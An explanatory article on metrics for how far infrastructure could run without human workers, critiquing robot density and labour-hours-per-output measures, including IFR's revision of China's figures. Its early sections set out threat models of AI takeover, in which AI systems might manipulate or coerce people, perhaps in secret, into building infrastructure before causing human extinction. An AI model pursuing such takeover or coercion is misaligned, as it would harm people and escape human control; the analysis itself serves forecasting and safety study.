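# Metrics for how far critical infrastructure can run without human workers

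## What such a metric has to measure

Metrics of infrastructure autonomy are meant to measure how much of power, water, transport, communications and the industries that supply them would keep running if the human workers left, and for how long. No official statistic measures this, so people use figures that exist for other reasons, such as the number of robots per factory worker, or figures that someone would first have to compile, such as the smallest crew that could keep a power grid running.

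Emergency planners care how far infrastructure can run without workers because they have to know which staff a water company cannot do without. The recent interest in this question comes from arguments about artificial intelligence.

### Extinction, takeover and dependence on people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a January post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She hoped it would be less ambiguous than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly an AI that can do the work humans can do). Her self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population qualifies if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human died at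 once. This requires deployment as well as ability. AI systems able to run power stations through robots would not qualify if people still did that work, because the robots would not be in place when the people died.

Cotra argues that AIs that want to survive have to reach this milestone of self-sufficiency before they wipe out humanity. Their hardware wears out, so if they killed everyone before machines could repair and replace it, they would eventually stop running.

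The conclusion does not cover AIs that are indifferent to their own survival or that misjudge how much they depend on people. Cotra adds that AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. They could also manipulate or coerce people into building the missing infrastructure, perhaps in secret. Good evidence that the grid still needs its line workers would therefore count against AIs deliberately causing human extinction in the near term, but much less against AI takeover.

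*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, produced forecasts of AI self-sufficiency that were decades apart. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written at length about robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he allows a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Few if any robots had the agility to fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers, according to an earlier article in his newsletter, Understanding AI.

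Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about robot bodies. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their control software is poor. Lee thinks that the hands are not good enough either, and that cost, durability and repair will hold robots back even after the hands improve. He cites Starship, whose delivery robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere when he saw them at George Mason University six years before the debate. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee can think of no major hardware breakthrough that they lacked. He would allow another ten to twenty years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to a hundred million or a billion cheap, repairable machines.

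Cotra speaks of millions of bodies, and the number of robots needed may matter as much as the dispute over hands. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that humanoid production is currently capped at roughly 500,000 a year, about thirty times present output, by the limited supply of high-precision reducers (the gearing inside a robot's joints). At that rate, a million robots would take two years to build and a hundred million would take two hundred years. The cap can rise. Any such forecast also depends heavily on how much human work the robots would have to take over, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

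Lee and Cotra also disagree about what would count as progress. Lee expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than using a humanoid. If specialised robots boomed and humanoids stayed rare, he would take that as a sign that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count any automation that takes over more of the chain as progress towards self-sufficiency. She also allows for a route that bypasses robots, in which superintelligent systems develop tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. The number of robots would be a poor measure of progress on that route.

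### Which systems count

A 2001 US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose loss would do debilitating harm to the country's security, its economy, or its public health or safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates their protection, lists sixteen sectors in *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industrial base, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services and facilities, healthcare and public health, information technology, nuclear reactors and materials, transport, and water and wastewater.

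CISA's list describes what a society of people needs, and an AI population would have no use for some of it. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, works out what an economy would contain if it made only what it needed to copy itself. Binder started from the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and replaced human labour with the equivalent chips and robots. Consumer goods and most services almost disappeared, leaving mostly construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry. An AI population would also need mining, because chips are made from quartz, but mining has no sector of its own on CISA's list. Whether critical infrastructure could run without people therefore depends partly on whom it is supposed to serve, although both populations would need energy,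 transport, communications and manufacturing.

Such a metric could measure either assets or functions. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy began by listing assets to protect and later shifted towards functions, such as whether electricity still flows when some equipment fails. Functions suit this question better, because a power station with no one to run it may be intact and still supply nothing.

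### Four abilities and two kinds of work

"Running without people" can mean at least four things, and a single figure often doesn't distinguish between them. Operating is the routine work that delivers a service. Maintaining means servicing equipment and replacing parts as they wear out. Rebuilding means restoring a system after damage or a long stoppage. Expanding means adding capacity, such as new plants, new lines or new chips. Keeping a city's tap water running through a three-week epidemic requires operating and some maintaining, while Cotra's milestone requires all four indefinitely.

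Machines can be able to operate a facility without workers but unable to maintain or repair it. Headlines about "lights-out" factories usually concern only operation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that some factories already run with nobody inside, but treats installation, maintenance and repair as a separate and harder problem. Breakdowns are not routine, and fixing them often requires dexterity in cramped spaces not designed for robots.

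Rebuilding may depend on knowledge that isn't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that no textbook contains. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on that knowledge, since automating those workers is profitable. If they haven't, she thinks the AIs may learn quickly enough to recover it by trial and error. Both positions rest on plausibility, but the example shows that measuring a working plant may reveal little about how hard it would be to start a stopped one.

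An economy may be able to expand a great deal and still be unable to run without people. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers an economy in which people must still do one task in twenty. He argues that workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. This seems sound as an argument about growth. But the same economy could still halt if its people died, because nobody would do the twentieth task and the other nineteen may be worthless without it.

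A separate distinction is between cognitive and physical work. *Intelligence saturation*, an essay on the economics of AI, divides the economy into things that people can do remotely, purely by processing information, and things that require a body on the spot, and stresses that each needs the other. Binder estimated the split by taking the occupations that his self-copying economy would need, breaking them into tasks using a US database of occupations, and weighting each task by the number of people who perform it. More than half of the work either would not be needed or could be done by a remote worker. Operating machines such as cars and cranes accounts for 6%, and reading instruments or judging things by eye for 8%. The remaining 33% requires movement and manual dexterity. These categories are Binder's own, and they describe what a human-level AI could do with suitable machines, which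 is much more than machines do now.

An AI can also direct workers without replacing them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, expects a stage of AI-directed human labour before fully autonomous factories. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch and advise them in real time. The note guesses that physical output might rise about tenfold in this stage, with a great many people still doing the physical work. Cotra described an extreme version to Lee, in which a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces sustain an AI population by following its instructions. Lee agreed that a society under AI direction could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but thought it would take far more than a thousand people. AI direction removes the need for expertise faster than the need for people, so a metric that records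 only skilled jobs would overstate how much the need for workers had fallen.

### The target quantity

An ideal metric, N(S, T), would report how many people a service S needs, by skill and by place, to keep running for a time T. It would be a table with a row for each skill and a column for each place.

The metric has to include skill because a thousand people who can follow instructions are easier to find, or to coerce, than a thousand fab engineers. It has to include place because people cannot be everywhere. In Lee's example, if the economy needs ore from a mine in Chile and the machines there need a person for the last 1% of the work, someone has to be at that particular mine. The metric also has to include time because the need for workers grows the longer the infrastructure runs. A town with a full water tower might need nobody for an hour, an operator by the next day, and eventually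 people who can make pumps.

Several ideas in the debate are special cases. Unattended running time is the longest T for which N is zero. The minimum workforce is N at a chosen T. Self-sufficient AI is the case where S covers everything involved in making and running AIs, including growth, and N stays at zero however long T is.

S also has to specify a level of output. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines "adequacy" as the first point at which machines alone can produce anything at all in a sector. "Parity" comes when removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. By her account, no major sector has reached even adequacy, because removing the people would still eliminate all output, as it always would have. That seems right for the long run, but it leaves out T. A grid need not fail as soon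 as its staff leave, and a metric should distinguish a system that lasts an hour from one that lasts a month.

Nobody measures N directly, because that would mean sending everyone home and waiting to see what fails, which no grid operator will do. Cotra similarly expects AI to become adequate for AI research without anyone noticing, because no one would hand the field to machines that could barely manage it. Governments come closest to measuring N when they plan for emergencies. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* refers to guidance that helps states, local authorities and firms identify the essential workers behind daily services, but identifying these workers doesn't show how few would be enough. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production and track how many people it needs, which she guesses is now in the tens of millions. She wants this tracked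 because once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough for a takeover. Until such a map exists, every available metric is a proxy for N.

### Three tests for a stand-in

A metric's validity is how closely it tracks the ability to run without people. Cotra's farming example shows how a reasonable-looking metric can fail. She thinks yields would fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, and by 100% without people, because the tractors would sit idle. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. The number of tractors per farm worker could therefore rise for a century, and track the contribution of machines quite well, while no farm could run without people.

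Data availability depends on how much of the system the data describe, how often they are published, what they cost to collect, and who controls them. The US input-output tables have good coverage, with 402 industries in the detailed version, and the government publishes them. But the underlying survey takes place only every five years and the tables take years to build, so Binder, writing in August 2026, had to use 2017 figures, which miss any automation since then. For many other metrics, private owners hold the data and may not want to publish how many people a plant needs at night.

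To resist misleading headlines, a metric should change only when dependence on people changes. The early US inventory of critical assets, though unrelated to automation, shows how a count can grow for other reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and came to include petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its entire light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered its subway stations individually. Most of the growth came from what people chose to report and how they divided it up. A count of robots, jobs or production steps can be distorted in the same way if the people compiling it can choose what counts as one.

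## Robot density

Robot density is probably the most widely quoted measure of automation, and the formula is simple:

robot density = 10,000 × industrial robots in operation ÷ people employed in manufacturing

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade association, publishes robot density figures once a year. *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas*, published in April 2026, gives the values for 2024. South Korea led with 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The United States had 307, and the world as a whole had 132. Even South Korea employed about eight people in manufacturing for every robot, and the world employed about 76.

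If machines are replacing people, the number of machines per person should rise. Takayuki Ito, then IFR's president, called robot density a "barometer" of automation in IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024). Whether it also shows how far anything could run without people depends on which robots and which workers IFR counts.

### Counting the robots

*World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) sets out the IFR's criteria for an industrial robot. The machine must be a manipulator, meaning a set of jointed or sliding segments such as an arm, and it must move along at least three axes. It must run automatically from a program that its owner can change without altering the machine, and it must be adaptable to a different job. It may be fixed in place or mobile.

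Much automation does not meet these conditions. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022), an academic review of IFR's data, gives conveyors, lifts and knitting machines as examples. IFR also excludes automated storage systems and most equipment that serves one particular machine, such as loaders for machine tools and devices that assemble circuit boards. Wheeled robots that carry goods around warehouses count as service robots, which IFR covers in a separate report. If one of them has an arm mounted on it, the arm counts as an industrial robot and the vehicle as a service robot. An industrial-style arm that mixes drinks in a bar counts in both sets of statistics.

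IFR estimates the number of robots at work, rather than counting them, by adding up the installations or shipments that robot makers and national associations have reported over the last twelve years. It assumes that every robot works for exactly twelve years and then stops. Japan is an exception, because the Japanese robot association calculates the country's total itself.

The latest figures show the rule's effect. The world stock was 4,664,000 robots in 2024, according to Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025), and IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that it rose 9% to a record 5 million in 2025. The stock grew by about 420,000, although factories installed just over 600,000 robots that year. Most of the difference of about 180,000 must be robots installed in 2013, which the rule removed from the count whether or not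 they still worked.

Müller acknowledges that the twelve-year service life is uncertain. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the average might be closer to fifteen years, while some newer low-cost robots may last less than five. IFR keeps the twelve-year assumption because it sees no feasible way to observe the actual stock of robots.

The robot count also has smaller problems. It misses robots that companies build for their own use, as Jurkat and colleagues note. Sellers may also overstate their sales. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that Chinese robotics start-ups have a motive to do so. These problems could plausibly shift a country's density by some tens of percent, but the errors in the employment figures have been much larger.

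### Counting the workers

Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026) lists the OECD, the International Labour Organization, Eurostat and national statistics offices as sources of IFR's employment figures. Because these figures arrive late, IFR often starts with preliminary or estimated numbers and revises them afterwards. Müller warns that this affects the densities more than the other statistics.

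IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) adds densities for 2025. The table gives the figures for three years as IFR announced them, in robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 770 | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 419 | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 295 | 307 | 323 |
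| China | 470 | 166 | 193 |
| World | 162 | 132 | 152 |

Robot density rises steadily in Singapore, Germany, Japan and the United States, as expected for a stock that changes slowly, but not in the other three rows. China's density appears to fall by almost two thirds in one year, and the world average falls by almost a fifth, although the number of robots grew in both cases.

### How China fell from third place to twenty-second

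In November 2024 the IFR announced that China had overtaken Germany and Japan, with a density of 470 in 2023. The figure was widely cited, often as evidence that China was using more robots than the United States even after allowing for China's size.

Amelia Michael was suspicious of it. IFR's full reports are behind a paywall, so she worked backwards from the public numbers in *China’s Robot Density is Overstated*, a post on her Substack newsletter. Rearranging the formula gives the workforce that IFR must have used:

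workers = 10,000 × robots ÷ density

China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023. Dividing that by its density of 470 robots per 10,000 workers gives a little over 37 million workers. Ito described China's manufacturing workforce as "around 37 million people" in IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*. Michael did the same calculation for the United States and Japan and got workforces close to the official figures, so the method seems sound.

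A count of 37 million manufacturing employees is far too low for China. Michael found a close match in the Chinese statistical yearbook, which lists 35.8 million in "urban non-private units", a category that excludes private companies and rural ones. She describes the category as a relic of the command economy, under which leaving out private firms made little difference. She reports that China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees across all types of employer, plus 18 million self-employed. Using the 105 million, she calculated a density of 167, well below the American 295.

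IFR's April 2026 release then put China at 166, citing updated data from the National Bureau of Statistics. Michael added a note to her post saying this was close to her own estimate. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because IFR's figure is for 2024, when China had more robots. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) gives 2,027,000. At a density of 166, that implies about 122 million workers, about 17 million more than Michael used.

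| Estimate | Year | Robots | Workers | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR, original | 2023 | 1.76 million | 37 million (implied) | 470 |
| Michael | 2023 | 1.76 million | 105 million | 167 |
| Michael's data with the self-employed added | 2023 | 1.76 million | 123 million | 143 |
| IFR, revised | 2024 | 2.03 million | 122 million (implied) | 166 |

The extra 17 million people are very probably the self-employed. IFR's growth figure also supports this. IFR described 166 as a 17% increase on the year before, which puts its revised figure for 2023 at about 142, and adding the self-employed to Michael's data gives 143 for the same year. If IFR did count them, the remaining disagreement is about whether a measure of factory automation should include people who run one-person workshops. There are reasonable arguments on both sides, and the choice changes China's density by about 15%.

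The correction moved China from third place to twenty-second, and from well above the United States to well below it. It did not change the count of China's robots, which is far larger than any other country's. Michael stresses that her criticism does not mean China is lagging in deploying robots, and that she has no reason to doubt IFR's count.

### A falling average and a growing stock

The Chinese revision also explains why the world average fell from 162 to 132 while the world's stock of robots grew by 9%. The same backwards calculation gives an implied world manufacturing workforce of about 264 million for 2023 and 353 million for 2024. China accounts for about 85 million of that 89 million increase, so almost all of the apparent new workers were Chinese employees whom IFR had previously left out.

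If the 2023 calculation also uses the larger Chinese workforce, world density for that year is roughly 122. On that basis, density rose by about 8% in 2024, which is much more believable than a 19% fall.

In the 2025 figures, world density rose by 15%, from 132 to 152, but density rose by only about 10% in Asia, 5% in North America and 4% in the European Union. It is hard to see how those increases could average out to 15%. The figures also imply that the world manufacturing workforce shrank by almost 20 million. IFR does not explain this in its release. Another revision to the employment data seems more likely than a collapse in manufacturing jobs that does not show up in the regional figures.

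South Korea shows a similar pattern. Its robot density rose by a fifth in 2024 and fell by an eighth in 2025, yet its factories have installed about 31,000 robots a year since 2019, according to IFR. With installations that steady, the number of robots in use could hardly have changed that much. IFR again gives no reason, and the most likely explanation is again the employment figures.

IFR called its 2025 figure of 152 a "new peak", although it had published 162 for 2023. The claim is defensible if the older figure is no longer valid, but a reader who finds both press releases cannot know that. IFR's earlier claim that world density had doubled in seven years compared 162 with 74. That comparison also needs recalculating, since both numbers may be based on a narrow count of China's workforce.

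### Raising density without a robot

Robot density can mislead even when every figure is correct, because it rises when the workforce shrinks. A country with 3,000 robots and 100,000 manufacturing workers has a density of 300 robots per 10,000 workers. If its factories dismiss 20,000 workers and the number of robots stays the same, the density rises 25%, to 375.

The dismissals could have happened for different reasons. Better software and conveyors may have taken over the work, so that the remaining 80,000 people produce as much as before and the country needs fewer workers. Or the least automated factories may have closed, and the country now imports what they used to make and so depends on workers abroad. Density is 375 in both cases because the formula doesn't include output. Hours of labour per unit of output would at least distinguish a more productive factory from a closed one.

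The same country could also double its manufacturing and its number of robots without changing its density, by building new factories exactly like the old ones. If it hired 10,000 more people to maintain its robots properly, its density would fall to about 273.

Small countries can reach high robot density fairly easily. According to IFR, Singapore's small manufacturing workforce allows it a high density with relatively few robots. A high ranking is therefore a poor guide to where production would hold up best without people; Singapore, for example, would still need its suppliers.

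Economists have mostly used IFR's data to study whether robots put people out of work. Jurkat and colleagues single out two studies as seminal, though both are now dated because their data end in 2007. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that employment and wages fell in the parts of the United States most exposed to robots. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared seventeen countries and found that robots raised productivity without clearly reducing total employment. Both studies examine the effects of adding a few more robots to an economy that still has its workers, so they reveal little about what would happen without those workers.

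### How well density tracks the need for people

The standard robot density figure covers only manufacturing, so it leaves out power, water and transport. IFR does record robots in "electricity, gas and water supply", and someone with the full database could work out a density for utilities. But that figure would count only robot arms, and utilities automate mostly with pumps, valves, switches and control software, so a pumping station that could run for a month without workers could easily have a density of zero.

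In chip factories, IFR counts the robots that move silicon wafers but not the dedicated handlers that pick and place finished integrated circuits. Two equally automated plants could therefore have different robot densities if they divided the work differently between robots and other machines.

IFR's figures also count every robot equally, whether it is a small arm that moves parts between trays or a large one that welds car bodies, and whether it dates from 1993 or 2019. Jurkat and colleagues point out that a robot stock adjusted for quality would have grown faster than the published one. Density may therefore understate how much robots can do, even though it overstates what that implies about the need for human workers. Jurkat and colleagues also cite IFR's estimate that the robot itself makes up only about a third of the cost of an installed system. The rest goes to computers, software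 and other equipment.

The most serious problem with robot density is that it doesn't measure which tasks robots do. Grant-Chapman and colleagues list the conditions that have traditionally favoured robots: repetitive tasks, predictable surroundings, large volumes, a need for precision, and owners who can afford the investment. Repair work in a damaged substation meets almost none of them. Factories buy robots first for the jobs that suit them best, so density can rise for decades while people still do the awkward jobs that a shutdown would expose.

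IFR's list of industrial robot applications has classes for handling, welding, painting and gluing, cutting, assembly, clean-room work and several other tasks, but none for repairing machines. The examples for its disassembly class are recycling and removing covers after processing. Some robots in the catch-all categories may do maintenance, but no one could tell from the totals.

Setting up robots also takes people. Müller describes system integrators, firms that buy robots and combine them with other equipment into an installation that a factory can use. Simple jobs may no longer need an integrator, since some makers now offer easier programming. For other jobs, a robot adds nothing to output until someone has designed a cell around it, and robot density does not measure that work. Similarly, the twelve-year service life applies to robots in factories where people look after them, and does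 not show how long robots would last without people.

The Chang'an car factory in Chongqing has more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles and completes a car every sixty seconds. Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe it as a "dark factory" that can in theory operate without any human labour. The factory's robot density might be very high, but even if the assembly line can run without people, that figure would not account for repairs or for the steel, glass, batteries and electricity that the line needs from elsewhere.

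People also do not become unnecessary at any particular robot density. If a factory with 1,000 robots goes from ten workers to one, its density rises from one million to ten million robots per 10,000 employees. With no workers, the density is undefined. But the factory with one worker may stop as soon as that person leaves, if the job is to clear jams. Density is therefore least informative when a factory has almost no workers, which is the case that matters most for arguments about self-sufficient AI.

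### Service robots and humanoids

One possible fix is to count service robots as well. This would add the vehicles that move goods around warehouses and factories, and some machines used outside manufacturing. But it would also add many kinds of machine, such as robot bartenders, that have little to do with critical infrastructure.

Humanoids are more interesting because, with the right hands, they could do repair work that fixed arms cannot. About 16,000 were sold in 2025, most by Chinese firms, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues. That is in line with Epoch AI's estimate of current output, but far fewer than the 600,000 industrial robots installed that year. Even if all those humanoids had been installed in factories, global robot density would have risen by only about half a robot per 10,000 employees.

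Many of the most publicised uses also need a person to pilot the humanoid remotely. The robot's body may be capable of the task, but the software to do it alone is not ready. Remote piloting can usefully move a worker from a dangerous site to a comfortable office, but the worker is still needed. IFR excludes teleoperated manipulators from its industrial statistics because it requires a robot to have some autonomy, but its service-robot statistics include such devices under certain conditions.

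IFR is starting a separate survey of humanoid robot makers and offers free results to those who take part. The survey would be much more useful for measuring dependence on people if it separated machines that work alone from those with human pilots, and machines in paid work from those in laboratories and demonstrations. A total of units sold would have most of the weaknesses of robot density, and it would also rely on figures from young companies that need investors.

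### What density is good for, and who can check it

Robot density still has advantages over metrics that have yet to be compiled. IFR publishes it every year for more than forty countries, using one set of definitions. IFR's members must submit their data, and IFR checks suppliers' reports against those from national associations. The robot data go back to 1993. Jurkat and colleagues call the IFR data the only reliable source for comparing exposure to robots across many countries over a long period.

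The long series has breaks, however. Before 2001, the Japanese figures included dedicated machines that IFR excludes for other countries. Until 2011, the American figures included Canada and Mexico. Calculating density over a long period also requires employment figures for the same years, as the Chinese case shows. Our World in Data's free density chart covers only 2023 and 2024, and gives robots per 1,000 employees, so its numbers are a tenth of IFR's.

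For questions about AI and physical industry, the raw counts seem more useful than the ratio. They indicate how many robots the world can make and install each year, which helps in estimating how quickly machines could replace human labour. IFR expects installations to rise from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029. That is about 7 or 8% a year, far slower than the explosive growth that some AI forecasts require. A sharp break from that trend would be important, and it would be harder to see in density, which also changes with employment.

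Anyone can read the headline figures, but IFR charges for the detail. The 2025 edition of the industrial and service robot reports, with access to the database, cost €2,500, according to the flyer for IFR's *World Robotics 2025* (2025). IFR does not sell company-level data, which only its statistical staff can see. Antitrust rules also prevent it from publishing any figure based on fewer than four non-zero reports, so it moves such figures into broader categories. Robots in a small country's power stations could therefore appear under "all other non-manufacturing branches" or "unspecified", even in the paid data.

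IFR posts its chapter on definitions and methods online, but the chapter refers readers to another part of the report for the sources of the employment data and the method of computing densities. Michael, who had no access to the full report, had to infer the size of the Chinese workforce from the published ratio and asked subscribers to correct her if she was wrong.

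## Labour hours per unit of output

Robot density doesn't include output. A second metric does, by dividing the hours that people work by the amount they produce:

hours per unit = hours worked ÷ physical output

Statistical agencies usually publish the inverse, output per hour, and call it labour productivity. A mine that uses a quarter of an hour of labour per ton of coal has a labour productivity of four tons an hour. The hours include only direct labour, meaning work inside the plant or sector that makes the product, so suppliers' labour needs a separate calculation.

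If hours per unit reached zero, nobody would be working in the plant or sector. Some heavy industries seem to have come most of the way to zero, with hours per ton down about 90% since the mid-20th century.

### Tons and dollars

Output has to be measured in physical units because money values change with prices. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Coal Report 2023* (2024), American mines produced 6.71 short tons of coal per employee hour in 2021 and 6.11 in 2022, a fall of 9% (a short ton is 907 kg). But the average price rose from $36.45 to $54.46 a short ton, so productivity measured in dollars rose by 36%, from about $245 to $333 an hour, even though each ton took more work.

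Statisticians try to remove the effect of price changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) divides most industries' revenue by a price index before comparing years, according to its handbook of methods, *Industry Productivity Measures*. It uses physical quantities for some industries in mining, utilities and transport. The price adjustment is sensible, but it adds a source of error because the index has to separate price increases from improvements in quality.

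Physical units also have a weakness, because the product can vary from one ton to the next. A ton of Wyoming's subbituminous coal contains less energy than a ton of Appalachian bituminous coal, and a ton of steel may be reinforcing bar or sheet for car bodies. Hours per ton therefore works best for a uniform product.

### Three long series

The table gives hours per unit for coal, steel and railways in the United States. The coal figures are from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), except for 2024, which is from the National Mining Association's *U.S. Coal Mining Productivity Trends* (2025). The steel figures are from NPR (2010) and Perry's *Increased Productivity is Eliminating Steel Industry Jobs, Not Imports* (2018). The railway figures are the inverse of an index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Transportation and Warehousing*.

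| | Start | Lowest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, minutes of work per short ton | 83 (1949) | 8.6 (2000) | 11.5 (2024) |
| Steel, hours of work per ton | nearly 15 (1950s) | 1.5 (2018) | 1.5 (2018) |
| Long-distance rail, hours per unit of traffic (2017 = 100) | 286 (1987) | 89 (2021) | 95 (2024) |

### Coal

Better machines and methods probably account for most of the fall in labour hours per ton of coal. Between 1949 and 2000, output per hour rose about sixfold in underground mines and nearly as much in surface mines. Mining also shifted to the surface, where each ton takes less labour. Surface mines produced a quarter of American coal in 1949 and almost two thirds in 2000. If the 1949 split had persisted, the average ton in 2000 would have taken about 12 minutes of labour instead of 8.6.

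Scale and geology also affect output per labour hour. In Illinois in 2023, mines producing more than a million tons a year averaged 7.94 tons an hour, against 2.41 for those producing 10,000 to 50,000, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Coal Mining Productivity by State, Mine Type, and Mine Production Range, 2023*. The agency's *Underground Coal Mining Productivity by State and Mining Method, 2024* shows a wider range between states, with 0.53 tons an hour for underground anthracite in Pennsylvania and 12.66 for underground coal in Montana. A national average can therefore change considerably just because mining shifts from one place to another.

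Closing less productive mines also raises average output per labour hour, even if no surviving mine needs fewer workers. Coal output rose from 5.2 to 6.2 tons per labour hour between 2011 and 2018, and Mining Magazine, reporting EIA's analysis, attributes this partly to the closure of smaller and less productive mines. The Appalachian and Interior regions also made more use of longwall mining, in which a machine shears coal from a long face with relatively little labour. Unlike closures, this reduces the labour needed at a given mine.

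Since 2000 the trend has reversed. A ton of coal took about a third more labour in 2024 than in 2000, though mines probably did not become a third less automated. EIA researchers point out that the seams being mined in the Powder River Basin of Wyoming and Montana, where the largest surface mines are, have become deeper, so miners have to remove more soil and rock to reach the coal. Weak demand may also have contributed. In 2023 US mines used 68% of their capacity, and they employed 1,894 more people than the year before to produce 2.7% less coal.

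### Steel

The press figures for labour hours per ton of steel are rough, and none comes with an explanation of how it was calculated. NPR gives nearly 15 hours for the 1950s and around two by 2010. Perry quotes an Associated Press report in which an analyst at S&P Global Platts gave 10.1 hours for the 1980s and 1.5 by 2018.

Employment figures suggest that the 1.5 hours a ton leave out many workers. Perry also reports that American steelmakers employed 143,000 people at the start of 2018. If each worked about 2,000 hours a year, at 1.5 hours a ton they would have made about 190 million tons, but the country makes around 90 million. The 1.5 hours may omit office staff, or the 143,000 may include workers at plants that shape steel bought from elsewhere. Either way, the hours per ton change by a factor of about two depending on who is counted.

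Part of the fall also comes from a change of process. Most American steel now comes from mini-mills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces, and some of them need only half an hour of labour per ton. Traditional mills start from iron ore and coking coal. Mini-mills need less labour partly because other workers have already turned the ore into iron, sometimes decades earlier, and others collect and sort the scrap. An economy that had to make all its steel from ore would need more hours per ton than mini-mills do.

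The official index of output per hour in US iron and steel mills has fallen recently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing* puts it at 70.9 in 2025, with 2017 as 100, so hours per unit of output rose by about 41% in eight years. Mills are unlikely to need 41% more labour to make the same steel. BLS measures manufacturing output as revenue adjusted for prices, and errors in that adjustment may explain some of the rise. Some of it could also have come from mills keeping their staff while making less steel.

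### Railways

BLS measures rail output by combining freight ton-miles and passenger-miles, so prices don't directly affect the measure. Labour hours per unit of this output fell by two thirds between 1987 and 2024.

In *Tracking productivity in line-haul railroads*, BLS economists Chansky and Schultz (2024) examined the later part of that fall and stressed a change in how railways organise their trains. Under "precision scheduled railroading", trains leave on time whether or not every customer's wagons are ready, and freight goes directly to its destination where possible, with less sorting at hubs. This needs fewer workers, locomotives and wagons. From 2012 to 2019, hours worked fell from 294 million to 261 million while output stayed roughly stable, and output per hour rose by 16.6%.

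The new system probably explains less of this than the article implies. CSX adopted it in 2017, Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific in 2018, and Kansas City Southern in 2019. By 2017 the BLS index had already risen 13.6% from its 2012 level. Canadian companies had adopted the system earlier, but they seem unlikely to account for most of the gain. Capital rose 19.5% over the seven years, so more equipment per worker is one plausible cause.

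Output per hour peaked in 2021, when traffic rebounded from the pandemic by 7.8% and hours fell by another 1.2%. The railways were struggling to find workers at the time, even though by this measure they depended on labour less than ever, and training a new worker takes from three months to a year. Empty containers piled up in Chicago when the West Coast needed them, and Union Pacific had to suspend some service for a week. Congested ports and a shortage of chassis also contributed, but Chansky and Schultz conclude that lower employment appears to have made the industry less able to cope with shocks. By 2023 output per hour had fallen 9% from its peak.

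### The hours that cannot be removed

Labour hours per unit of output is an average, but a system's ability to run without people depends on which hours are essential. The difference is clearest in a plant with a fixed crew.

Suppose a plant needs ten people to watch the controls, clear blockages and repair the machines, however much it produces. Each works 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 20,000. If the plant makes 100,000 tons a year, each ton takes 12 minutes of work. If a second production line doubles output and the same crew can look after both lines, each ton takes 6 minutes. At a million tons, still with ten people, each takes 72 seconds.

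Hours per ton have now fallen by 90%, about as much as in American coal mining between 1949 and 2000. But the plant still stops if the ten people leave, and N, the number of people needed to keep the service running, has not changed.

In general,

hours per unit = F ÷ Q + v

where F is the number of hours the plant needs at any level of output, Q is the output, and v is the extra work that each unit requires. Automation that reduces v is real progress. But F ÷ Q also shrinks as Q grows, even if nobody automates any part of F. Very low hours per unit may therefore mean that the plant hardly needs people, or that it is very large.

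A freight train once had a crew of up to five, according to Chansky and Schultz, and now usually has an engineer and a conductor, so it needs fewer people to run. Doubling the train's length with the same crew would halve the crew's hours per ton-mile, but the train would still need both people.

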